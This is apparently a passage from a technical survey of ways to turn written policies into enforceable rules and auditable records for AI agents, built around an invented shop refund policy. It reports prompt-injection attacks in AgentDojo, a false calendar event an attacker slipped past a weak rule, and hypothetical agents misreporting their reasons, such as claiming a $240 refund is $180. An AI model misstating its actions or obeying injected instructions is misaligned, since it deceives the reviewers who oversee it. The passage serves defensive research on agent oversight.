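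*AGENTEST* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the coverage check. It has a language model quote the passage behind each rule it extracts from an agent's instructions, then asks the model whether each passage that no rule quotes contains a missed requirement. This finds omissions that a reader of the finished rules would easily overlook, but a model still makes the final judgment.

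Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE's validated translations on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies. Some of their retail rules track each order's original payment method from one tool call to the next, as REF-7 would require. With the rules, average task success across three frontier models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. Checking an action usually took less than a millisecond. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, the rules cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but they also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%.

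Mondl and colleagues translate written policy into Cedar rules in a loop. One model writes the rules, a program rejects those with bad syntax, contradictions or conditions that can never apply, and other models compare the remaining rules with the original text. The input was an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. An earlier team had written code by hand for 23 of those rules. Mondl and colleagues tested the new rules on recorded runs that the hand-written code had already guarded. The agent tried to change a record in 86 of these runs, and the new rules blocked 85 of them. Mondl and colleagues take their higher block rates as evidence of wider coverage. However, they did not measure whether the agent could still do its job, and rules that block nearly every change may be too strict.

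Another approach is to translate the same sentence several times and compare the results. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) generated ten formulas for each input and used an SMT solver to group those that were logically equivalent, even if they were written differently. The more groups the formulas fall into, the more likely the sentence is ambiguous or difficult. They used the groups to train a small model, which matched the reference formula on 44.1% of a logic benchmark at the first attempt and on 55.2% within ten attempts. Agreement among formulas is only weak evidence that they are correct, since a model can make the same mistake ten times. A shop translating REF-7 also has no reference formula to compare with.

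A model's approval of its own translation is even weaker evidence. In Ishay and Lee's main tests, each model decided when its program was finished. The share of accepted programs that gave wrong answers ranged from 5% for the strongest model to 37% for the weakest.

### NOMOS and rules that cannot work

NOMOS, the compiler built by Yu and colleagues, turns a policy into rules for a gateway. It works in four passes:

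1. An ordinary program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It runs five times, and only rules that win a majority vote survive.
3. A program checks each proposed rule against the list of available tools and their inputs, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. A program writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

In the second pass, the language model can only write rules that consist of "block when" and a condition from a fixed list, which people prepare once for each domain. When the researchers earlier let a model write rules freely, some of its rules blocked exactly the cases that the policy allowed.

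The model proposed 79 rules for the airline in τ²-bench and 53 for the shop. The third pass found structural faults in 29 of the airline rules and 7 of the shop rules. After duplicates and minority proposals were removed, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. The table lists the faults, with invented examples for REF-7.

| Fault | What it could look like for REF-7 | Airline (of 79) | Shop (of 53) |
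|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applies to every tool without good reason | The refund limit also governs parcel tracking | 11 | 2 |
| Rule reads an input that the tool lacks | The rule reads "amount", but the tool calls it "refund_total" | 8 | 1 |
| Confirmation required just to read data | The customer must say yes before the agent looks up an order | 5 | 0 |
| No available tool can satisfy the rule | The rule needs an approval, but no approval tool exists | 5 | 0 |
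| Rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | The agent needs approval before it can ask for approval | 0 | 4 |

The last fault came from a clause requiring the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two that perform it, so no customer could have got past this step. In a separate run with all the checks switched off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not work. A stronger model made some of the same mistakes.

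With the checks on, the share of changes that broke the policy, under the stricter reading of "confirmation", fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Yu and colleagues judged the results with separate, hand-written rules, because judging the gateway by its own rules would favor it. The airline agent made only a third as many changes, because the gateway refused so many, but it still completed slightly more of its tasks.

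#### The rule that never fired

A rule that never blocks anything is harder to notice than one that blocks everything. Yu and colleagues found this fault in security policies they wrote for AgentDojo. One rule was meant to stop the agent from sending things to unknown recipients. It checked an input called "recipient", but several of the tools it governed had no input by that name. The email tool, for example, used "recipients". This version of the gateway treats a prohibition as not triggered when its input is missing, so the rule looked correct but never blocked anything. In the tests on Slack, a workplace messaging service, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded, all through a rule with this fault.

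The repair compares the input names a rule reads with those the tool accepts. When they don't match, NOMOS substitutes a broader rule that blocks any action whose target the user did not name. With the repair, successful attacks fell from 15 to zero, but the share of ordinary Slack tasks the agent completed also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%. With no rules, the agent had completed 90.5%.

Most of that drop in task completion comes from what the working rule requires. Users of a messaging service often ask an agent to act on something it has to find by reading, such as a link that a colleague posted. Nothing in the rule distinguishes such a link from one that an attacker planted. On the banking tasks, where users mostly name the payee or pay someone they have paid before, rules of this kind lowered task completion only from 79.2% to 70.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Enforcing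 the payment-method clause in REF-7 should also have little effect on task completion for a similar reason, since the shop already knows which card the customer used.

#### Faults that static checks miss

A well-formed rule can still be wrong. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model's rule passed every structural check, but it forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that had ended successfully. The shop could likewise replay a new rule over last year's refunds before switching it on.

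Other rules were weaker than the clauses they came from. One clause let the agent create a calendar event only if the user had asked for that event, with that title and those participants. The compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some change, so an attacker got a false event about a hotel room into the user's calendar.

The compiler also missed some clauses without warning. It proposed rules from only 8 of the 12 sections of the shop's policy. Of the shop's 40 remaining violations, 21 fell under two clauses it never encoded, one of which governed where refunds may go. The researchers' hand-written rules had also missed a refund to the wrong card at first.

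### Proofs against a specification

Bhat and colleagues try to reduce how much code a person has to read. In their basic method, a language model writes a small verifier for each rule. For example, if a policy allows refunds only to the original payment source, the verifier takes the order number, the payment source and the refund's destination, and runs just before the agent cancels an order.

The stricter version uses Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The model writes a formal specification of the policy, then the verifiers, then a proof that each verifier agrees with the specification in every case. A person still has to compare the specification with the policy, but no longer has to inspect the verifiers. On telecom tasks from τ²-bench, a mid-sized model scored 32.17% without verifiers, 83.77% with Lean verifiers and 87.70% with Python verifiers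 that people had checked.

Translating the policy accounts for only part of that improvement. Verifiers based on the policy alone raised the score to 42.11%. The score reached 71.10% after Bhat and colleagues studied a few recorded runs and added rules that the policy had left out or misstated. For instance, the policy allowed the agent to add "at most 2GB" of data when the tasks required exactly 2GB, so even a perfect proof that the agent followed the written policy would not have caught the error. The rest of the improvement came from checks based on the individual user's request.

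Vague policies caused a different problem. One safety benchmark has a policy against calling tools before having the necessary information, but it doesn't specify what information is necessary. The generated verifiers were too cautious and blocked some legitimate calls.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

REF-7 does not state that the person asking for a refund must be the person who placed the order, though everyone at the shop would assume so. Rules that translate every sentence of REF-7 would still let a stranger trigger a refund on order 1107.

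Quan and colleagues built AgenTest to look for such gaps. It collects rules from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, then asks a language model what else a business of that kind would expect. It writes each rule as "given, when, then". For the shop, a rule might be "given a refund above $200 with no approval, when the customer asks for it, then the agent must not pay". A simulated customer then tries to make the agent break the rule.

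AgenTest produced 551 rules from the three τ²-bench domains, and human reviewers judged 88.0% of them correct. Of the 66 incorrect rules, 30 had no basis in their source, 19 contradicted the instructions or tool descriptions, and 17 left out a condition. The reviewers judged all the rules from tool descriptions correct, but only 80.6% of those inferred from general knowledge. A shop should therefore treat inferred rules as suggestions for the policy's owner to consider before any are loaded into a gateway.

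In the tests, agents built on one model broke 89 of the rules, and agents built on another broke 121. Of these rules, 45 and 44 respectively appeared nowhere in the agents' instructions or tool descriptions. In one case, an airline agent added a bag to another customer's reservation and charged that customer's card. Its instructions required it to identify the user, but nothing said that the user had to own the reservation. A check of the final database alone would have missed about 60% of the runs with a violation.

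### Conflicting rules and changing versions

Written policies often contain rules that conflict. People resolve these conflicts without noticing, but a program needs an explicit order of priority. FORGE lets a denial override any permission, which is a sensible default for security. However, this default would disable the goodwill clause in REF-7 if someone encoded that clause as a separate permission. A late goodwill refund would match both "deny if late" and "allow if goodwill", and the denial would always take precedence. The exception has to be written into the denial rule, as in the answer set rule above.

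If two rules require contradictory states before the same tool can run, NOMOS removes both rules from that tool. The agent can keep working, but neither rule protects the tool any longer. For a payment tool, it would be safer to stop and ask the policy's owner.

A written policy sometimes allows more than one answer. In 94 of the 300 baggage questions that Nair and colleagues tested, the solver found two or three valid results, because the airline's rules did not specify which of a passenger's bags travelled free. The researchers set the solver to choose the cheapest result. Passengers would probably want that, but it is a policy decision, and the encoding should record it as one.

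If the shop drafts a fourth version of REF-7 with a $250 limit, an SMT solver can search for a refund that the third and fourth versions treat differently, such as a $230 refund made without approval. This is a good way to find unintended changes. The solver can't determine which version applies to an order placed under the old policy and returned under the new one, and REF-7 doesn't specify it, so the shop has to decide.

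The encoding can also change while the policy stays the same. When Yu and colleagues ran their compiler's model again on the same two policies, they got 8 and 4 rules instead of 10 and 5. A decision record should therefore identify the compiled rules as well as the policy version, because "REF-7, version 3" alone would not show which rules the gateway had applied.

### A correct check of the wrong rule

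One of NOMOS's airline rules blocked every change to the flights or cabin of a basic-economy booking. The clause behind it says that such flights cannot be modified, but another clause lets passengers upgrade the cabin while keeping their flights. The rule therefore refused some legitimate upgrades. The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used as a reference contained the same mistake. When they compared the two sets on recorded conversations, the reference rules matched all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals, including the wrong ones. They found the error only by having another model review refusals against the full policy and then checking the ones it flagged against the transcripts.

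The same could happen with order 1107. Suppose a translator attaches the approval to late refunds instead of large ones:

permit = (d ≤ 30 ∨ p) ∧ m ∧ c

This rule is well-formed, uses only values the shop has, and can both permit and refuse refunds. It is true for order 1107, because 22 days is within the window. The verifier would evaluate it correctly, a Lean proof could confirm that the code matches the formula, and the record would show that the $240 refund complied with REF-7.

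## Systems whose recorded reason is the rule that decided

The agent on order 1107 chose to pay $240 and separately wrote a sentence about why, so the sentence could misdescribe the choice. Some systems instead evaluate explicit rules, act on the result and log that same evaluation, so the logged rule is the one that produced the result. This guarantees a faithful record only for the part of the system that runs on rules, and those rules may still translate the policy poorly.

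### Policy engines

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine, a program that other software consults before it acts. Suppose the shop's payment software has to ask OPA about every refund. In OPA's rule language, Rego, the approval clause of REF-7 could look like this:

```
deny contains "approval required above $200" if {
    input.amount > 200
    not input.approved
}
```

The other three firm conditions get similar rules, and the software pays only if no denial comes back. For order 1107, the log entry would look roughly like this, with fields from Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* and invented values:

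```
{
  "decision_id": "b41c-1107",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-14T10:42:00Z",
  "bundles": {"refunds": {"revision": "REF-7-v3-build-2"}},
  "path": "refunds/deny",
  "input": {
    "order": 1107, "amount": 240, "approved": false,
    "days_since_delivery": 22,
    "original_method": true, "customer_confirmed": true
  },
  "result": ["approval required above $200"],
  "ids": ["REF-7.approval"]
}
```

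The input is everything the engine received about the refund. The revision identifies the package of compiled rules, and the last field lists the labels of the rules that evaluated successfully. Like a Faramesh record, the entry omits the agent's claim about the limit, so it shows why the engine refused the refund but not why the agent requested it.

The label and the revision are more reliable than the message. A programmer wrote "approval required above $200" next to the condition, and the message doesn't update when the condition changes. If someone raises the limit in the condition to $250 and forgets the message, the entry for a refused $260 refund will still give the limit as $200. When a refund passes, no denial rule fires, so the entry lists no rule unless the shop also writes and labels a rule for permitted refunds.

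An auditor replays the decision by loading the same revision, submitting the logged input again and comparing the results. OPA logs the input itself, whereas Faramesh keeps only a hash of each action. But OPA logs only an identifier for the rules, so the shop has to keep every old package. A rule may also fetch data during evaluation, such as an approval from another server, and the data may have changed since. OPA can log what each call returned so that a replay uses the original data, but it omits these results when the entry would be too large to upload.

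A shop can also configure the log in ways that prevent a replay. OPA can erase or overwrite sensitive inputs before upload, and it lists the affected fields in the entry. If the shop hides the amount, nobody can rerun the approval rule on that entry. OPA can drop classes of decision, such as every permitted request, and it discards entries above a rate limit if the shop sets one. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that OPA made no decision.

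OPA's creators founded Styra, whose *log-replay* runs past inputs through a changed policy and reports which decisions would differ. The comparison assumes that the requests would stay the same under the new policy. If the shop raised its approval limit, the agent might start to offer larger refunds, and last year's log would not include them.

### Decision tables

Managers who don't read Rego may prefer a decision table. Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard from the Object Management Group, defines how such tables work. Each row gives conditions and an outcome, and a dash means that any value will do. REF-7 without its goodwill clause fits in five rows:

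| Row | Days since delivery | Original payment method | Customer confirmed | Amount | Approved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 30 | – | – | – | – | Refuse |
| 2 | – | No | – | – | – | Refuse |
| 3 | – | – | No | – | – | Ask the customer |
| 4 | – | – | – | Over $200 | No | Ask a supervisor |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | – | Pay |

Order 1107 matches rows 4 and 5. A DMN table's *hit policy* determines what happens when several rows match. Under the "first" policy, the engine uses the topmost matching row, here row 4, and returns "ask a supervisor". If the engine logs the row number, anyone at the shop can look up that row.

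The hit policy affects how many of the reasons are recorded. Under "first", the record for a refund that is both late and too large contains only "row 1". A customer who gets an exception to the 30-day window would only then learn that the refund also needs approval. The "collect" policy returns every matching row, although row 5 would then need its own conditions.

### Agents with explicit beliefs and goals

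A policy engine answers one question at a time, while belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents choose whole courses of action based on goals and beliefs that a program can read. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) explains that the model draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view of people as planners. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are what it wants, and intentions are what it has committed to doing.

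A programmer gives the agent a library of plans, each with a trigger and a condition. The agent adopts a plan π when an event matches the plan's trigger and the agent's beliefs B satisfy its condition γ(π), which *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) writes as B ⊨ γ(π).

A refund agent of this kind might have one plan for paying directly, which applies only if the amount is within the limit, and another for asking a supervisor. If it falsely believed the limit was $250, it would pay the $240 directly, and its log would show that belief next to the plan it chose. The shop could then rule out that the agent had given in to an insistent customer, which the sentence on order 1107 leaves open.

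Harbers, Van den Bosch and Meyer (2010), in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, did early work on explanations of this kind. Harbers's group used fixed patterns to pick reasons out of an agent's tree of goals and plans. A later algorithm, which Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, extends, works for any such tree. It answers "why did you do X?" by starting at the action and climbing towards the main goal, collecting reasons of three types:

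- desires, which are the goals above the action in the tree
- beliefs, which include the conditions that made the action possible and the failed conditions that ruled out alternatives
- *valuings*, which are preferences over alternatives that were also available

The standard example is an agent that wants coffee. It can get coffee from the staff kitchen, which requires a staff card, from the machine in its colleague Ann's office, or from a shop, where it has to pay. The agent fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. When asked why it fetched the card, it gives six reasons: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was out, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

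People usually have an alternative in mind when they ask why. Winikoff's method gives a contrastive explanation, which leaves out every reason that doesn't bear on the choice between the two options. If the question is "why your own card instead of a colleague's?", the remaining reasons are that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, full explanations grew longer as cases became more complex, but the median contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once the full one passed ten reasons.

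The valuings, or stated preferences, are the weakest part of the record. In the basic algorithm, when an agent takes one of two available options, the explanation states that it preferred that option. This only restates the choice, unless the agent also stores what it values about each option. Programmers can also leave a priority implicit in the order of an agent's rules, so that the agent always tries one plan first and has no stored preference to report.

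A faithful explanation doesn't necessarily reassure people. Winikoff showed 104 participants six scenarios with a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, using explanations drawn from the systems' actual decision structures. On a five-point scale, participants who read contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who read full ones, with medians of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither type produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, participants given the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those given no explanation. User trust is therefore a poor measure of whether a record is faithful.

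The raw log of a BDI agent is too detailed for most readers. In *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) convert logged events into short narratives at different levels of detail. Developers see plans being selected and suspended, while designers see that a new goal led to an intention and then to an action. A level for ordinary users, in business terms, is still future work. Yan and colleagues suggest that the framework could also cover agents built on language models. For those agents, the recorded reason would no longer be guaranteed to be the one that decided the action, because a "belief" that a language model writes down need not determine its next step.

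### Traffic rules with a margin

REF-7 mostly needs yes-or-no answers, but a car's compliance changes from moment to moment, and the severity of a violation matters. Engineers therefore often write traffic rules in *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. One version, signal temporal logic, also gives each rule a *robustness* score. For an "always" rule, the standard score is the smallest margin by which the car meets the rule at any time. A negative score means a violation.

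National Highways' *Tailgating and how to avoid it*, guidance from the body that runs England's motorways and major roads, tells drivers to leave at least two seconds to the vehicle in front. If v(t) is the car's speed and d(t) the gap, the required gap is 2v(t), and the score is

ρ = minₜ [d(t) − 2v(t)]

At 15 m/s the car needs 30 m. With a gap of 26 m, its margin is 26 − 30 = −4 m. An invented eight-second log could include that moment:

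| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Required gap (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 36 | 30 | +6 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 26 | 30 | −4 |
| 6 | 13 | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| 8 | 12 | 29 | 24 | +5 |

The score for the whole log is −4 m, which can be traced to two measurements at a particular second. For an "eventually" rule, such as returning to the lane after overtaking, the score is the largest margin instead, because meeting the rule once is enough.

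The minimum does not depend on how long a violation lasts, so a car that follows 4 m too closely for a minute gets the same score as one that does so for an instant. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that combines the size of a violation with its timing. A log should therefore record which measure produced the score.

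The verdict also depends on which rule the engineer encodes. German law requires a gap large enough to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks driving decisions proposed by a language model, uses a formula for this that can be written as

d_safe = v²/(2|a|) − v_lead²/(2|a_lead|) + v·t_r

where a and a_lead are the hardest braking each vehicle can manage and t_r is the reaction time. If both cars travel at 15 m/s and brake equally well, the first two terms cancel. With a reaction time of one second, the safe gap is 15 m, so the 26 m gap that fails the two-second rule passes this one with 11 m to spare.

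### Rulebooks

Sometimes a car can't satisfy every rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to rank rules, developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule gives a possible course of events a score, which is zero for full compliance and rises with the severity of the violation. A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with priorities among them. Course x is at least as good as course y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, x breaks some higher-ranked rule less.

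Suppose an obstacle blocks a car's lane and the car is going too fast to stop. It can hit the obstacle or cross a double solid line into an empty lane. Crossing breaks the line rule but avoids a collision, and the collision rule ranks higher, so the planner crosses. Its record can list both options with their scores and the priority that decided between them. Here, that priority both justifies the violation and explains it, because the planner used it to choose.

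Rules can be ranked in ways that many people would dispute. In a second version of the example, another car is approaching in the opposite lane, so both options end in a collision. Censi and colleagues give avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault priority over avoiding other collisions, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. A log would show this reason accurately, but not whether legal fault should count for more than, say, the number of people hurt.

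A rulebook can also leave rules unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of property safety and animal safety. If two options differ only on unranked rules, something else in the planner, not the rulebook, decides between them. Censi and colleagues have developers add priorities until no such gaps remain, and the record must then identify the added priorities as well. Halder and colleagues require a complete ranking from the start. When their planner encounters a broken-down vehicle, it ranks a path that passes the vehicle and returns to the lane above one that makes slightly more progress but stays out of the lane.

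Priorities may also change with the situation. In *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for self-driving cars, an ambulance on duty may rank progress above keeping to its side of the road. An ordinary car that left its side of the road would need a different justification, so the log has to include the ranking that applied and the fact that made it apply.

In *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) audit rule violations by ships. Under the international collision rules, one vessel in a pair must give way and the other must hold its course. When three vessels converge, one of them may have to do both at once. The researchers call a violation *forced* if any other course that complied better with the broken rule would have done worse on a rule that ranks above it or has no ranking relative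 to it.

In seven simulated encounters with two to four vessels, the chosen courses involved no collisions and 13 violations, and the audit classified all 13 as forced. "Forced" overstates what the audit tests, because neither giving way nor holding course has priority over the other. A vessel that breaks one duty to keep the other therefore passes, even though it could lawfully have done the opposite. The result also depends on the limited list of courses available to each vessel, and Lercher and colleagues acknowledge that a longer list could change some classifications.

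In four further runs, one vessel ignored the rules and headed straight for its goal. The audit identified that vessel in three of them. In the fourth, the rules required the vessel to hold its course anyway, so its behaviour was lawful even though it ignored them. An audit of behaviour can't detect this, but a log of the vessel's own planner would show that the planner never evaluated the rules.

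A log of rule scores can also show compliance with rules that were never tested. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) includes a catalogue of 25 driving rules for evaluating a planner. The entries for turn signals and lane selection are described there as placeholders that no behaviour can violate. A reader who saw only the scores would find perfect compliance with both rules, whatever the planner did.

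### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an *ethical black box*, modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard. The box is a device or software module that securely records the robot's sensor data, decisions and motor actions so that investigators can study accidents and near misses.

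*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) adds the high-level decisions of the robot's AI to the time-stamped sensor and motor data, because from that data alone an investigator could see that a robot turned left but would have to infer why. Storage is limited, so new records overwrite old ones. Flight recorders keep 17 to 25 hours, while a car's recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds would cover a car crossing a line to avoid an obstacle, but probably not an earlier decision to take that road.

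*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a box that records the internal states of a robot's *ethical governor*, the component that applies ethical rules to the robot's actions. From these records, an investigator could "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". This is plausible if the governor applies explicit rules. If it were a neural network, its internal states would be millions of numbers, and recording them would not by itself provide a readable reason.

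Investigators also need practice with such data. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident in which a volunteer wore a powered exoskeleton. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and witnesses, then considered their testimony alongside the box's data. Staging an accident is a sensible way to develop a procedure, but it can't show how often the data would reveal the cause of real accidents.

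### Inputs from learned components

All these records start from inputs that the rules take as given. A car's planner may log that it crossed the line because an obstacle blocked its lane. If the vision network mistook a shadow for an obstacle, the log still accurately records how the planner decided. Stored camera images would let an investigator find the mistake, but not learn why the network made it.

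Robustness scores have the same weakness. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) points out that an error in the score of a basic condition passes into the score of the whole rule. For example, National Highways advises drivers to at least double the two-second gap on wet roads. At 15 m/s with a gap of 40 m, a car has a margin of +10 m if the road is dry and −20 m if it is wet. A car that misclassifies a wet road as dry will log that it complied with 10 m to spare when it was at least 20 m too close.

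BDI agents check whether new information conflicts with their existing beliefs before they adopt it, so they accept a false report that is consistent with those beliefs. In *SanDRA*, a language model proposes the driving decisions. The formal check can show whether a proposed manoeuvre is compatible with the traffic rules, but not why the model proposed it.

In REF-7, the customer's confirmation is the input vulnerable to error if a language model has to infer it from the chat. When the model mistakes a vague reply for a yes, OPA logs "customer_confirmed: true" and applies the rule correctly. A replay would repeat the mistake because it starts from the logged value rather than the chat. The shop can make the error easier to find by storing the customer's exact words and the version of the model that interpreted them.

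## Comparing an agent's stated reasons with independent facts

A policy engine logs the rule it evaluated to reach a decision, but a language model can write any reason next to an action. The shop can still use the model's reason by treating it as a set of untrusted claims to check. For example, it can check "below the approval limit" because its own systems hold both the amount and the limit.

Zhu and Wang worked out this method in detail. Their verifier runs in a gateway before the agent acts and doesn't treat anything in the agent's explanation as fact. It can use the explanation as a reason to block or delay a refund, but not to permit one.

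### The explanation object

The agent submits a structured explanation with each tool call. The server compares most of the explanation's fields with values from sources the agent doesn't control. The examples for order 1107 are invented.

| Field | What the server compares it with | Possible entry for order 1107 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent class and summary | Intent certificate (the summary has no effect) | Refund |
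| Selected tool and reason code | Tool registry and the list of tools permitted for this request (the reason code has no effect) | Refund tool |
| Policy basis | Current permissions, rule numbers and policy decision | REF-7, version 3; no approval needed |
| Expected effect | Payload, the tool's known behaviour and the intent certificate | Refund at most $240 on order 1107 to the original card |
| Risk tier | The server's own risk rating | Medium |
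| Uncertainty | Nothing, but high uncertainty leads to review | Low |
| Untrusted context | The server's record of untrusted material the agent read | Customer's chat messages |
| Evidence references | Current hashes of the intent, policy and payload | Three hashes |

The *payload* is the set of arguments in the tool call, such as the order number and the amount. The *intent certificate* is the server's record of what the user's request covers, including the permitted operations, targets and limits. Here it would list a refund of up to $240 on order 1107, because the customer confirmed that amount.

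The object has no field for the delivery date, so it cannot hold the claim "within the window". The shop could add a typed claim for the number of days or leave that condition to the ordinary policy check.

### From claim to decision

The verifier works in six stages:

1. **Parse.** It checks the format and size of the explanation and rejects any that contain raw copies of untrusted documents.
2. **Resolve facts.** It loads the current intent, tool, policy, permitted tools and context records for this agent and application.
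3. **Normalise.** It puts the claims and the facts in the same form, so that "refund" in one can match "refund" in the other.
4. **Compare.** It tests each claim against the corresponding fact.
5. **Route.** It combines the results into one decision.
6. **Record.** It stores the results, reason codes and hashes, without the raw text.

Each comparison has one of four results. A *match* means the claim agrees with the fact. A *hard* result is a contradiction on something critical, such as the wrong order, an amount outside the bounds or an undeclared untrusted source. A *soft* result is a weaker problem that a person should look at, such as an understated risk or missing policy evidence. The result is *unknown* if the server has no usable value to compare with.

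A match maps to allow, a soft or unknown result to review, and a hard result to deny. The strictest result wins. With the order allow < review < deny, the decision on the explanation is

d_E = max(results of all comparisons, r)

where r is review for a high-risk tool and allow for any other. The gateway then combines this with ordinary authorisation, d₀, and with the final controls on the action's effects, d_X:

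d* = max(d₀, d_E, d_X)

The action can go ahead only if d* is allow. It follows that an explanation can never widen the agent's authority:

- A maximum is at least as large as each of its members, so d* ≥ d₀ and d* ≥ d_X.
- The explanation enters only through d_E, so no choice of words can bring d* below the stricter of d₀ and d_X.

The proof covers the formula but not the reviewers. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that a verified explanation may make a reviewer overconfident, even if the facts behind it are wrong.

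### Two claims about a $240 refund

Amounts have to pass a test with two inequalities:

payload ≤ claim ≤ permitted intent

The first stops the agent from understating what it is about to do, and the second stops it from claiming permission to do more than the customer requested.

Suppose the agent calls the refund tool with $240. The table compares a false claim that the refund is at most $180 with an honest claim of $240. In both cases, the agent also claims that no approval is needed.

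| Comparison | Claim of $180 | Claim of $240 |
|---|---|---|
| Payload ≤ claim | 240 ≤ 180 is false: hard | 240 ≤ 240 is true: match |
| Claim ≤ intent | 180 ≤ 240 is true: match | 240 ≤ 240 is true: match |
| "No approval needed" | REF-7 requires review: soft | REF-7 requires review: soft |
| Ordinary authorisation | Review | Review |
| Decision | Deny | Review |

Without the check on the claim, the first refund would have gone to a supervisor with an explanation that described a $180 payment. A hurried supervisor might have approved it.

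In the case of the honest claim, REF-7 alone would have sent the refund to review. The claim doesn't change the outcome, but the shop can see from it that the agent misunderstood when approval is needed, which the shop couldn't learn from a policy refusal alone.

If the shop put the $200 limit in the intent certificate instead of the policy, the honest $240 claim would fail the second inequality. The gateway would then deny the refund without giving a supervisor the chance to approve it.

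Review creates a draft that can't move money. If the supervisor approves the draft, the gateway must reload all the facts and recompute the decision. The formula as written would send a high-risk tool back to review every time, so a working system also needs a way for a recorded approval to satisfy the review requirement. Zhu and Wang did not test the step from approval to payment.

### Test results

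Zhu and Wang wrote 136 scenarios from eight kinds of task, such as creating an expense or deleting a record. In 96 of them, the explanation or the action contradicted a critical fact. Another 32 needed review because of a softer problem, and eight had no defect. They ran the full verifier and three weaker versions on all 136. In a second test, they connected the verifiers to a server that could create drafts but not carry out actions, and counted how many of 48 hard contradictions became drafts.

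| Version | Hard contradictions allowed (of 96) | Hard contradictions that became drafts (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts any written justification | 60 (62.5%) | 48 |
| Checks only that the required fields are present and valid | 55 (57.3%) | 44 |
| Compares the claims only with the payload | 35 (36.5%) | 28 |
| Full check | 0 | 0 |

The first version stopped 36 contradictions because they involved high-risk tools, which go to review automatically. It did not examine what the justifications claimed. The third version caught false amounts and wrong targets but missed contradictions with the user's intent, the current policy or the sources the agent had read. If an agent makes the same mistake in its tool call and its explanation, the two will match, so finding the error requires checking them against outside facts.

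The zero in the last row shows that the verifier follows its specification, which Zhu and Wang also used to write both the scenarios and the expected answers. If the specification omitted a common kind of false claim, the scenarios would omit it too. No explanation in the main test came from an agent at work, nobody tried to get around the verifier, and the code and detailed data are not public. Zhu and Wang also disclose that they are affiliated with Accentrust, which maintains OpenPort, the software the method builds on.

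A smaller test used tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark of malicious instructions hidden in data, and included 12 attacks on a banking agent. Even the weakest version allowed none of them, because the banking tools were high-risk and every call went to review. The full check denied all 12 instead of sending them to review, which would save a reviewer some work but blocked nothing that would otherwise have gone through.

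The researchers also had four open-weight models make 224 attempts at writing explanations. The verifier's decision matched the expected one in 71 of 96 first attempts. After feedback, it matched in 66, because eight explanations got worse and three got better. The models repaired 19 of 32 explanations the researchers had deliberately broken. When a later version of the verifier rechecked the saved claims, the three counts fell to 70, 65 and 17.

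Most failures involved format or availability. Two models agreed on every first attempt, a third often produced output that the program couldn't parse, and the fourth often returned no response. No action that should have been denied was allowed. But the prompts gave the models the server's facts, so the test measured how well they could fill in a form. It couldn't show how often a working agent misstates its reasons.

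The full check took at most 0.33 milliseconds in 95% of cases, and the whole path to a draft took at most 1.45 milliseconds. Everything ran in memory on one machine, so a shop that has to query a carrier and an approval system over a network should expect longer delays.

### Signed facts in place of claims

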